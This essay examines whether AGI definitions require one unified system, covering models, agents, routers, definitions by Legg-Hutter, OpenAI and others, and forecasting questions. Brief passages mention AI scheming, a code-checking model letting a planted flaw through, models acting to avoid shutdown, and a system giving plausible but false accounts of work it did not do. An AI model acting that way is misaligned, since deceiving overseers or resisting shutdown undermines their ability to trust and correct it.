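# AGI defined as one AI system that performs every intellectual task

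## What does it mean for AGI to be one system?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is about as capable as a human at most intellectual tasks. Its usual opposite is narrow AI, such as a program that only plays chess. Definitions of AGI differ, and many people assume without noticing that a single system does all the work. Under a single-system definition, ten programs that together covered every task would not be AGI, however good each one was.

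This definition combines three requirements: breadth (which tasks the AI can do), level (how well it does them, and compared with whom), and unity (whether one system does them all). An AI can easily have level without breadth, like a chess program that beats every human, or breadth without much level, like a chatbot that gives mediocre answers on every subject.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for judging AI agents, puts breadth and performance on separate scales. The breadth scale runs from an agent that masters one game but cannot transfer the skill to anything closely related, to a system that can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks. What belongs in that range is not fully settled. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, explains that physical work dropped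 out of common definitions because machines kept struggling to handle objects. That left roughly what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. It is also unclear whether "every task" means a list or an open-ended ability. The overview in IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* includes the capacity to acquire new skills efficiently, and a system could pass every item on a list without being able to do a task that was not on it.

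"Human-level" is not a fixed standard. As *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out, people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities. One solution is to specify a kind of human, as *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does with its "well-educated adult". This choice also affects whether AGI is being compared with one person or many. A well-educated adult is one person, but a standard of expert performance in every field would require AGI to match a group of people, since no one person is an expert surgeon, tax lawyer and particle physicist.

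Some researchers drop the requirement that AGI be one system. In Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, general ability belongs to a growing pool of task-focused services. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork" AGI, a group of agents none of which is an AGI alone.

### Models, systems and agents

A model is one trained network with one set of learned numbers, called weights. In a phone's translation app, the network that translates is a model, and the whole app, including its text box and language menu, is an AI system. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents and found that the line between the two was often blurred. They propose defining a model as trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them, and a system as one or more models,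 an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects everything. Under the European Union's AI Act, models similarly "do not constitute AI systems on their own".

A mixture of experts is usually one model, although it looks like many. Developers train the whole network together, and only some of its parts are active for each input. A chatbot with this design might use one group of parts for one word of a question and a different group for the next. Sun and colleagues count it as a single model because the parts jointly produce one result and do not work separately.

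A tool is something a model can call on for a result, such as a calculator or a web search. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. In a coding assistant, the harness opens a file, asks permission before deleting it and resumes the job after an interruption. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* argues that ability belongs to the model and harness together, since a strong model can do badly on long tasks if it lacks structured memory and a way to recover from errors.

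An agent is a model that has been placed in a harness, given a goal, and allowed to choose its own actions over many steps. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of an agent planning a poetry reading. The agent has to settle the venue, the guest list and the scheduling conflicts, which the user mostly hasn't thought about.

A router decides which model or agent handles each request. In a shop's help chat, for example, it might send refund questions to one model and delivery questions to another. A multi-agent system has several agents that communicate, such as one that looks for flights, another that looks for hotels, and a third that checks the budget. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) count a system as one agent if a single language model controls all the perceiving, planning and acting in one loop, even when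 it uses tools or checks its own answers. A single agent also has one continuous memory of the job, while agents in a team have to condense what they know into messages, which loses some of the information.

### Four things "one" can mean

We can't count AI systems by counting machines. Arbel and colleagues note that a single conversation with a language model can jump between many chips in different parts of the world. People who talk about "one AI" usually mean something less physical, and they tend to conflate four ideas.

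One of them is *one model*, meaning that the same weights do everything. This is the most precise of the four, but it is still somewhat ambiguous. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, separates a strict reading, where the weights must be identical, from a looser one, where two models count as the same if developers tuned both from the same original.

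"One system" can also mean *one product*, with a single name and a single interface. The user can learn little from these about what lies behind them. Sun and colleagues observe that companies often sell a model bundled with safety filters and preset instructions and call the whole package a "model". *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what the individual is when people talk to a language model, describes a system that switches between a standard model and a reasoning model within one chat.

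A system can also be one in the sense that it is *one agent*, with common goals and a common memory guiding everything it does. *AEROS* (2026), a design for robot software, describes this as a single locus of identity, memory and decision authority. Most people probably picture this when they imagine an AGI as a "someone", although such an agent need not be conscious.

Last, "one system" can mean that AGI has *one owner*, a single person or organisation that can change the system, switch it off or decide who uses it. Ownership depends on people and contracts, so nobody can determine it by examining the software. Arbel and colleagues use two terms to separate ownership from agency. "Thin" identification finds the owner by tying an AI's actions to a responsible human, while "thick" identification finds the agent by sorting AIs into units with stable, coherent goals.

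*Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* gives two thought experiments in which models and agents don't match one to one. In the first, Claude and GPT, which come from rival companies, take turns writing replies, and training rewards them as if they were a single player, which pushes both towards one goal. In the second, one model plays a red, a blue and a green player in a game, and training rewards each colour's moves only for that colour's success, so the same weights are trained towards three competing goals.

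### A switchboard with ten specialists

Suppose one company trains a general model that can do ten jobs, including translation, contract review, medical questions, chess and bookkeeping. A rival trains ten specialists, one for each job, and puts a router in front of them. Both products have the same text box and get the same scores on all ten jobs. The table shows whether the rival's specialists and router count as one system in each sense, and covers two other cases that cause similar confusion.

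| | One model? | One product? | One agent? | One owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists behind a switch | No | Yes | Not without shared goals and memory | Only if one company controls all ten |
| A general model with a calculator | Yes | Yes | Yes, while it works on a task | Usually |
| A thousand copies of one model | Yes | Only if they all sit behind one interface | Only if they share goals and memory | Only if one party controls every copy |

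The switchboard is not one model, because it has ten sets of weights, plus the router's own if the router is a trained network. A mixture of experts also has a router and experts inside it, but each expert is a fragment that its makers never designed to run alone, whereas the company could sell the switchboard's chess specialist separately.

The system is just as clearly one product, but whether it is one agent depends on details that test scores don't measure. In the plain version, the router sends each request to one specialist, which answers it. Nothing carries over to the next request, and the ten specialists have no common goal. If the company adds a shared notebook and a manager that divides big jobs among the specialists, definitions of a single agent can disagree. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) reserves the term "single-agent" for systems with "a single reasoning locus with one goal", so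 a manager with ten reasoning specialists under it would still be a team. Arbel and colleagues count by goals instead, and if all eleven parts reliably pursue the same ones, their approach suggests that the system is one agent.

Ownership depends on the contracts. If the rival company built all ten specialists, it controls all of them. If it rents seven from other firms, it controls only the switch and the other three, and any supplier could pull out.

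The two companies' products also differ in ways their scores don't show. A malpractice claim requires both law and medicine, but a simple switch can send it to only one specialist. An eleventh job has no specialist until somebody trains one. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) favours societies of specialists over a single all-knowing model, provided the specialists cover enough domains, resolve conflicts among themselves and pass structured information to one another. A simple switch doesn't meet the last two conditions. Kriuk's independent monograph, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes covering many tasks from adapting to a new one without a person redesigning or retuning the system. Kriuk rates large general models as excellent at the first and only partly capable of the second.

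Some people who say a switchboard "isn't really AGI" may be objecting to its lack of breadth, meaning that it cannot handle anything new, and not to its ten sets of weights. If the specialists and their manager could learn an eleventh job without help, only people who care about unity for its own sake would still object.

The general model with a calculator is an easier case. The calculator has no trained parameters, so there is still one model. The model controls when to use the calculator and what to do with the answer, so there is still one agent. But the calculator, which is part of the system but not the model, does the arithmetic, so anyone who wants one *model* to do every task has to decide whether using a calculator counts.

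The case is harder when the calculator is replaced by a more capable tool, such as a chess specialist, and harder still when it is replaced by a second agent that can plan and search by itself. In *AEROS*, agents negotiate with one another but call tools, and a sub-model that keeps no memory between calls counts as a tool. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a main agent that creates sub-agents as it needs them and delegates work to each one through a tool call. These sub-agents look like tools under the *AEROS* rule because they are called, although the work they do makes them look like fellow agents. There may be no deep fact about whether they are tools or agents.

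A thousand copies of one AI model could count as one system or as many. The weights are identical, so there is one model, but the copies might run inside a law firm's software, a school's tutoring app and a video game. If people can download the weights, the copies might also have a thousand owners. Biology has a similar puzzle. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, describes a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. Cutting one down leaves the others standing, yet by some estimates the grove is the largest organism on Earth.

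The useful test of whether AI copies count as one agent is whether they share goals, regardless of how alike they look. Arbel and colleagues explain why with a story about twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as *either* of them gets what she wants, punishing one achieves nothing, and the law has to treat them as one.

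### Why the count matters

Each sense of "one" raises a different concern. If AGI is one model, an error in its weights affects every copy, whether the copy is used in a law firm or a school. The problem can extend to closely related models. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* gives shared training history as a reason to expect scheming, in which an AI hides aims its developers did not intend, to be correlated across AIs.

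If AGI is a single agent, the worry about unified goals arises. The same post considers a model that writes some code and then, in the same session, checks that code for security flaws. Internal signals from the writing stage are still available during the check, so a plan to let a flaw through could carry over. Starting the check with a fresh opening prompt makes those signals unavailable, even though the weights have not changed. Shutting an AI down raises the same question about where its goals are. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models have acted to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise can reassure a model only if its goals belong to the weights, rather than to a particular conversation or a swarm of copies.

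The difference between a product and the models inside it matters to anyone who has to test the system or answer for it. A test of the product measures whichever models the router picked. The product's maker can also be at fault when the model's maker is not. Sun and colleagues describe China's AlienChat case, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat app over obscene material and found the fault in their system, not in the underlying model.

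Having a single owner raises the worry about concentrated control, and dividing the work among specialist models does not automatically prevent it. A company that replaced its general model with ten specialists it also owned would have as much power over its users as before. The specialists might also share the same faults if the company had tuned them all from one original model.

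## Which definitions of AGI ask for one system?

Most definitions of AGI refer to a single system, such as "an AI" or "a system", but don't limit what it contains. A program that routes each task to a specialized model could therefore qualify if it had enough of these models. The stronger idea, that a single mechanism should do everything, comes from psychology and is older than the term AGI.

### Newell's single system and Minsky's society

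In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Allen Newell (1972), a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology, commented on the papers at a psychology symposium. He thought they were excellent but did not combine into a larger understanding of the mind. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as people's ability to recognise large numbers of pictures, and 24 either-or questions that they used to explain them, such as whether the mind does things one at a time or in parallel. Psychologists kept running new experiments, but these did not settle the questions.

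Newell argued that the trouble arises partly because people can do the same task in different ways. When a result contradicts a theory, its supporters can suggest that the subjects used a method nobody had thought of. If each theory covers only one small task, nothing from other tasks rules that out.

One of Newell's remedies was to keep all the small tasks but "construct a single system to perform them all". The system would take the instructions for each experiment and carry it out, using the same memory and basic operations every time. Suppose that in one theory of how people multiply 17 by 638 in their heads, fetching a digit from memory takes a tenth of a second, and in another theory, of how people recall lists, the same step takes half a second. Each theory can fit its own data, but one of them has to change if they are combined in a single system. Newell also suggested writing a program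 that could take a standard intelligence test, which is close to what *A Definition of AGI* proposed half a century later.

Newell pursued the idea for the rest of his career. In the early 1980s he, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom built Soar, a program that uses one set of mechanisms for every task. Soar stores knowledge as if-then rules. When the rules don't settle what to do next, it treats the choice as a smaller problem, solves it, and saves the solution as a new rule. Newell's 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*, presented Soar as a candidate theory of the whole mind.

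This is a good argument for requiring one system if the goal is to explain human minds. A psychologist learns little from ten unrelated programs that imitate ten human skills, because a person does all ten with one memory. Somebody who only wants contracts reviewed and chess games won doesn't have this reason to care whether one system does both.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, thought the mind itself was more like the ten programs. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described it as a crowd of simple processes, none of them intelligent. He called them agents, though they are far simpler than today's AI agents. In his best-known example, a child builds a tower of blocks using an agent named Builder. From the outside, Builder seems to know how to build towers, but it can only switch on other agents that find a block, pick it up and put it on top. Minsky expected intelligence to come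 from the variety of such parts and not from any one principle.

The two views are closer than they look, since Soar contains many rules and Minsky's agents all belong to one body. But if Minsky was even roughly right, people aren't strictly single systems, and a definition that compares AI with people can't reasonably require AI to be more unified than people are.

### How the term arose

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on military technology. Gubrud meant AI systems that could rival the human brain and do almost any job in industry or war that would otherwise need a human mind. In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel as a book title.

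Both men were reacting to an AI field full of programs that each did one thing. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov the same year as Gubrud's paper. Legg and Marcus Hutter later observed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes the early AGI researchers as iconoclasts in a bad decade for the field. Goertzel recalls that if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase".

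The early definitions differed on whether AGI had to be one system. A large collection of programs could meet Gubrud's definition, which is mostly about jobs. The definition in the book that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin requires AI systems to have some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", and to be able to learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. It is hard to see how a loose collection of programs could have self-control, so this definition leans towards a single agent.

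Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, records another view from this community, that AGI must be a general *system* and not just a general *algorithm*. A method for training neural networks is a general algorithm, since developers can use it to make a chess program and then a translation program, but they have to apply it to each new problem themselves. A general system takes on new problems after its release without anyone changing its source code. The switchboard meets this standard only if it can train an eleventh specialist itself.

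### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turned the idea of general intelligence into a formula. Their starting point is that an intelligent agent can achieve its goals in many different environments. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and pays the agent if it correctly guesses the number of heads. The formula is:

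Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives a probability for each observation and reward that could come next.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate, on the condition that the rewards in any one of them never total more than 1.
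- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means that we add up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the final score, the agent's "universal intelligence".

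An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one scores about 500 times as high as an agent that earns all the reward in the complex environment and none in the simple one. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to favor agents that prefer simple explanations, which they regard as part of intelligence.

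Deep Blue scores very low on universal intelligence. It gets a lot of reward in chess, but chess has little weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue fails everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, usually picks the best one so far and occasionally picks at random. The crude learner scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

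The formula scores only behaviour. Legg and Hutter allow π to be any rule, even a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. A thousand programs therefore count as one agent if together they take in one stream of observations and send out one stream of actions.

Some kinds of disunity still lower the score. In another example in *Universal Intelligence*, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate, which requires remembering its last action. The plain switchboard has no shared memory, so it couldn't do this reliably. If its specialists could do only their ten jobs, it would also score low, as Deep Blue does, because those jobs would not include the simple environments that carry most of the weight. A shared memory and an ability to learn would fix both faults, and a team of programs can have both.

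The measure's main drawback is that no program can compute K exactly. Researchers can only approximate the score, so the measure works as a definition of general intelligence but not as a practical test for it.

### The definitions clause by clause

Later definitions mostly replace "all environments" with things people do. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade AI from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" and suggest that their second level, "Competent AGI", best matches many earlier ideas of AGI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, define AGI and then artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far surpasses it.

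Katja Grace and colleagues survey AI researchers about when "high-level machine intelligence," rather than AGI, will arrive. They use the term to mean that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined the related term "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

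| Definition | Breadth | Level | Unity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | Plural "systems", which could mean each one or all together |
| "Competent AGI" in Morris and colleagues | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | At least the median of adults who have the skill | "An AI system", with no limit on what is inside |
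| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten cognitive domains | A well-educated adult | "An AI", with suspicion of tools that cover for a weak ability |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers | Plural "machines", without human help |
| Transformative AI | Whatever tasks produce the effect | Enough to transform society | None |
| AGI in Genewein and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks | The median human | One system against one person |
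| ASI in Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all human tasks | Beyond large groups of experts | One system, which may be millions of instances |

The plural "systems" in OpenAI's Charter is ambiguous. It could mean that each system can do the work alone, or that the systems can do it together. Most readers probably take OpenAI to mean the first. The word "autonomous" may matter more than the plural, because a collection of tools that wait for instructions would not be highly autonomous even if it could do every job in the economy.

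Morris and colleagues like that OpenAI's definition is about performance rather than mechanism, but they point out that some kinds of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. Making money is also weak evidence of generality. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, and *A Definition of AGI* objects that a narrow technology like the iPhone can make billions too.

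The first principle in Morris and colleagues' framework is to judge capabilities, not processes. So although they write of "an AI system", they don't object to a composite. Their table of examples includes Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that passes small jobs to a crowd of human workers. They list it under "General" in the row for things that involve no AI. The service counts as general because someone in the crowd can probably do whatever you ask, even though no single worker can do everything.

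They are much more careful about level. A Competent AGI has to match the median of people who have the relevant skill, so evaluators would compare its English writing only with that of fluent, literate adults. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, and "Virtuoso", where they place OpenAI's definition, means the 99th. They leave the breadth requirement open, but expect that an AGI would have to pass a very high percentage of tasks, though probably not all, since people are uneven too. *Defining AI Agents* reports Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's criticism that the framework treats generality as yes-or-no. They propose five degrees instead. With degrees, we could give partial credit to a collection of specialists that covered a third of human tasks, without deciding whether it was "general".

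#### Does outside help count?

*A Definition of AGI* comes closest to addressing what is inside the system. It explicitly excludes a "superhuman aggregate" of the combined knowledge of well-educated people. It also warns against "capability contortions", in which an AI uses a strength to hide a weakness. Its main example is web search, which makes up for unreliable recall and hides the AI's lack of a memory that grows with experience.

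The paper's concern is with parts that stand in for an ability the system should have, not with parts in general. It suggests that long-term memory could be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. The "AI" it scored also had several parts. It tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which a router chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. GPT-5 scored 57% of the way to AGI on this scale in 2025, with a zero for storing long-term memories.

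Burnell and colleagues, who work from a similar list of ten mental faculties, take nearly the opposite view of tools. They would judge the whole system, including any built-in tools and modules. They argue that developers often don't disclose what is inside a product, that the pieces may be hard to separate, and that the human brain has modules too. They admit it is awkward that a model's intelligence then depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

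Brain damage can take away a person's language but leave the ability to play chess or do mathematics. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, says that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models. If he is right, a language model is in one respect more of a single system than a person is.

Which view of tools is better depends on what you want to know. If you want to know whether a product can do your accounts, there is no good reason to take away its calculator. But its abilities without tools are a better guide to how it will handle a job for which nobody has built a tool, and in that case *A Definition of AGI* is right to treat tool use with suspicion.

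Neither view treats intelligence as one undivided ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rejects "monolithic competence" and describes general intelligence as being good enough in all domains at once. This affects how to combine the domain scores. An AI with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth has an ordinary average of 90%, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) is zero. The paper compares averages that penalize a weak domain to different degrees. A heavier penalty makes the breadth requirement stricter but doesn't test whether the AI is one system, since a team of specialists could have perfectly even scores and a single model very uneven ones.

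*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the 2025 definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether good answers to prompts are enough. An AI could perhaps score 100%, and so qualify as AGI, without pursuing any goal of its own for more than a minute, which would surprise people who imagine AGI as a "someone".

#### Definitions without a single system

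High-level machine intelligence does not require a single system. The survey's "unaided" means without human help, so machines may help each other, and a thousand specialised machines would meet the definition if together they covered every task. The definition covers what machines could do, whether or not anyone would let them, and excludes tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

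The definition of transformative AI also drops the breadth requirement. One narrow program could count if it changed the economy enough, and so could a million mediocre ones. This definition suits people who mainly want to prepare for the consequences, but nobody can tell whether an AI is transformative by examining it, because that depends on how society uses it. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that a system *can* do the tasks, whether or not anybody deploys it.

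### One person or millions of instances

Genewein and colleagues define an AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single median human, while their ASI may be a collective of millions of instances acting in parallel. They deliberately set the bar for ASI high so that they don't have to separate individuals from collectives. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in about a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because humans with unlimited access to new technology could in principle build an ASI first and ask it for the answer.

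The high bar solves the problem for ASI but not for AGI. If a system outperforms an entire research field at everything, whether we count it as one mind or a million makes little difference to the label. But suppose a thousand instances, each worse than a median person at most tasks, can match a median person when they work together. Whether AGI exists then depends on whether we compare the human with the group or with a single instance.

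Genewein and colleagues don't settle this case, but they list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. In patchwork AGI, the collective comes earlier, before any single member has reached human level.

### Objections to the word "general"

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a range of definitions, including an account by Attard-Frost (2023) in which intelligence depends on the relations between agents, their environments and whoever is measuring them. Attard-Frost did not offer this as a definition of AGI. But if the account is right, intelligence isn't located inside any system, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is in one system or many.

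Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, make a more direct attack in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that human intelligence is not general, so a definition that uses humans as the model of generality is confused. Evolution made people good at what kept their ancestors alive, such as walking and planning, and people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever. Ordinary computers beat him easily, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

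Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. They claimed that human brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

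Goldfeder and colleagues seem to have the better argument in that exchange, but the disagreement matters less than it appears to, because a definition can use human breadth as a yardstick without claiming that humans can do everything. *A Definition of AGI* uses people as its reference because they are the only existing example of general intelligence, and Burnell and colleagues propose a concrete comparison group, a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Carlsen's losses to computers don't make it any harder to compare an AI with those adults. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and he is probably right, but an arbitrary point can still be a useful reference for measurement, as the freezing point of water is for thermometers.

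Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are arguing about a word. They reply that how a field words its goal affects what people build, and that imitating humans is too narrow a goal. Their reply has some merit, because none of the human-based definitions of AGI counts useful abilities that no human has.

Their other argument is practical. They expect an AI trained to fold both proteins and laundry to do worse at each than a specialist would. They base this partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, a result about averages over all possible problems, and partly on "negative transfer", in which tasks that share one network compete for its capacity and interfere with each other. But they make an exception for a system that recovers specialisation internally, through routing or dedicated sub-models. Their argument therefore applies only to a single undivided model that does everything,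 which no definition in the table requires.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly an agent picks up new skills. Under this definition, a single system must be able to learn the tasks, but separate systems could perform them. For example, one adaptable learner could produce a protein specialist and a laundry specialist that don't share a network.

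The proposal also keeps more of AGI than the paper acknowledges. "Any task humans can do" still requires human breadth, and the proposal adds a requirement of superhuman performance. It doesn't define what makes a task useful, so somebody still has to decide which non-human tasks count.

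## How could a test show that one system did everything?

A forecast or bet about AGI needs a more precise meaning of "one system" than a definition does, because someone eventually has to decide whether the event has happened. The most careful attempt to spell out the requirement comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its two long-running AGI questions, one about "weakly general" AI and a harder one about general AI, both count only "a single unified software system".

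### The Metaculus questions

The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), has four tasks. The system must chat well enough to pass for a person, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the maths section of the SAT from pictures of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The Decoder, a technology news site, says the standard is what a typical college graduate can easily do.

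The general question, Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is harder. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces its wording as of March 2026. The system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions and try to unmask it;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, once somebody has given it suitable robot hardware;
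- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many subjects;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first answer.

Another forecasting site, Manifold, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which also requires at least 75% in every exam subject. Without this minimum, a system could fail one subject completely and make up for it in the others.

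"Unified" means that the system is integrated enough to explain its own work. For example, it should be able to give its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and name the parts while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a set of cobbled-together sub-systems, each specialised for one of the tasks, rather than to test introspection as an extra skill.

In 2020 this was a serious obstacle. The programs that played Montezuma's Revenge well couldn't produce language, and the language models couldn't process the game's images. Suppose a developer had combined one of each, with a switch that sent each task to one or the other. If a judge asked why the player went back for a key, the switch would send the question to a language model that had no information about the game being played.

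But a system made of separate models can easily pass the check. If the game player logs every move and the chatbot reads the log, the chatbot can fluently explain moves it didn't choose, and its explanation could be plausible but false. A unified system might also fail, just as most people who can ride a bicycle can't explain how they keep their balance. At best, the check tests for shared memory, which is part of being one agent, but it can't establish that one model did all the work.

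A task that needs several abilities at once would be a better check. For example, a judge could put an arithmetic mistake in the instructions for the car, then ask about it while the robot is holding the wrong part. A collection of specialists might pass, but only if its parts shared information very well, and then there would be less reason to deny that it was one system. The testers should also lock the model version and software settings before the first task. Otherwise a company could pass the exam with one model and build the car with another, under the same product name.

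Neither Metaculus question has resolved. In the second half of 2026, the estimated date for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. The estimated date for general AI was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

The estimate for general AI had moved about three years earlier since October 2025. The estimate for the weaker version had moved only six weeks earlier, after slipping to June 2028 on Metaculus in between. The small change is odd, because AI improved a lot during that year and the weaker version has the easier tasks. The likely explanation is that the question also requires somebody to test one system on all four tasks and announce the result, and no company has much to gain from exploring an Atari game. The date therefore depends partly on whether forecasters expect anyone to run the test. The Decoder reported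 an earlier estimate of January 2026, which has passed.

### A bet on ten tasks

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* contains a different list of ten tasks, agreed on by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide.

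Competent people do six of the tasks: follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies without inventing facts, learn almost any new video game within hours, write legal briefs without imaginary cases, and write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Another is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery good enough for a Nobel.

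The bet's condition is that "there exist AI systems" that can do eight of the tasks, so on a literal reading one system could write the briefs and another the screenplay. Marcus's wording is stricter in *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, which records his prediction that "no single system" would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

A common complaint is that the list sets too high a standard. One reader of Marcus and Brundage's post objected that very few people can write a Pulitzer-level book, and *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consulting firm Forrester, makes a similar criticism. Only seven of the tasks are below prize level, so an AI must complete at least one prize-level task to reach eight. The bet is therefore too hard as a test of human-level ability, and it is too lenient about whether a single system does all the tasks.

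### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Forrester quotes Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". According to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Huang's earlier standard was whether AI could create a billion-dollar company. Meeting that standard wouldn't show that one system did everything, because a company can use many AI systems.

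On 10 September the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, published a review titled *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The review notes that neither man had named a definition or a test, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted, so it compares Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

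For Turing's imitation game, the review lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. These share a brand name with Astra but are different models, so the evidence supports a claim about the product line more than one about Astra.

The clearest case of two systems sharing the work is the Navier-Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI announced a solution within days of the AGI claims. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised it, translating it into a language that lets a computer check every step. As the AGI Society points out, Astra does not necessarily have every ability that several systems have between them.

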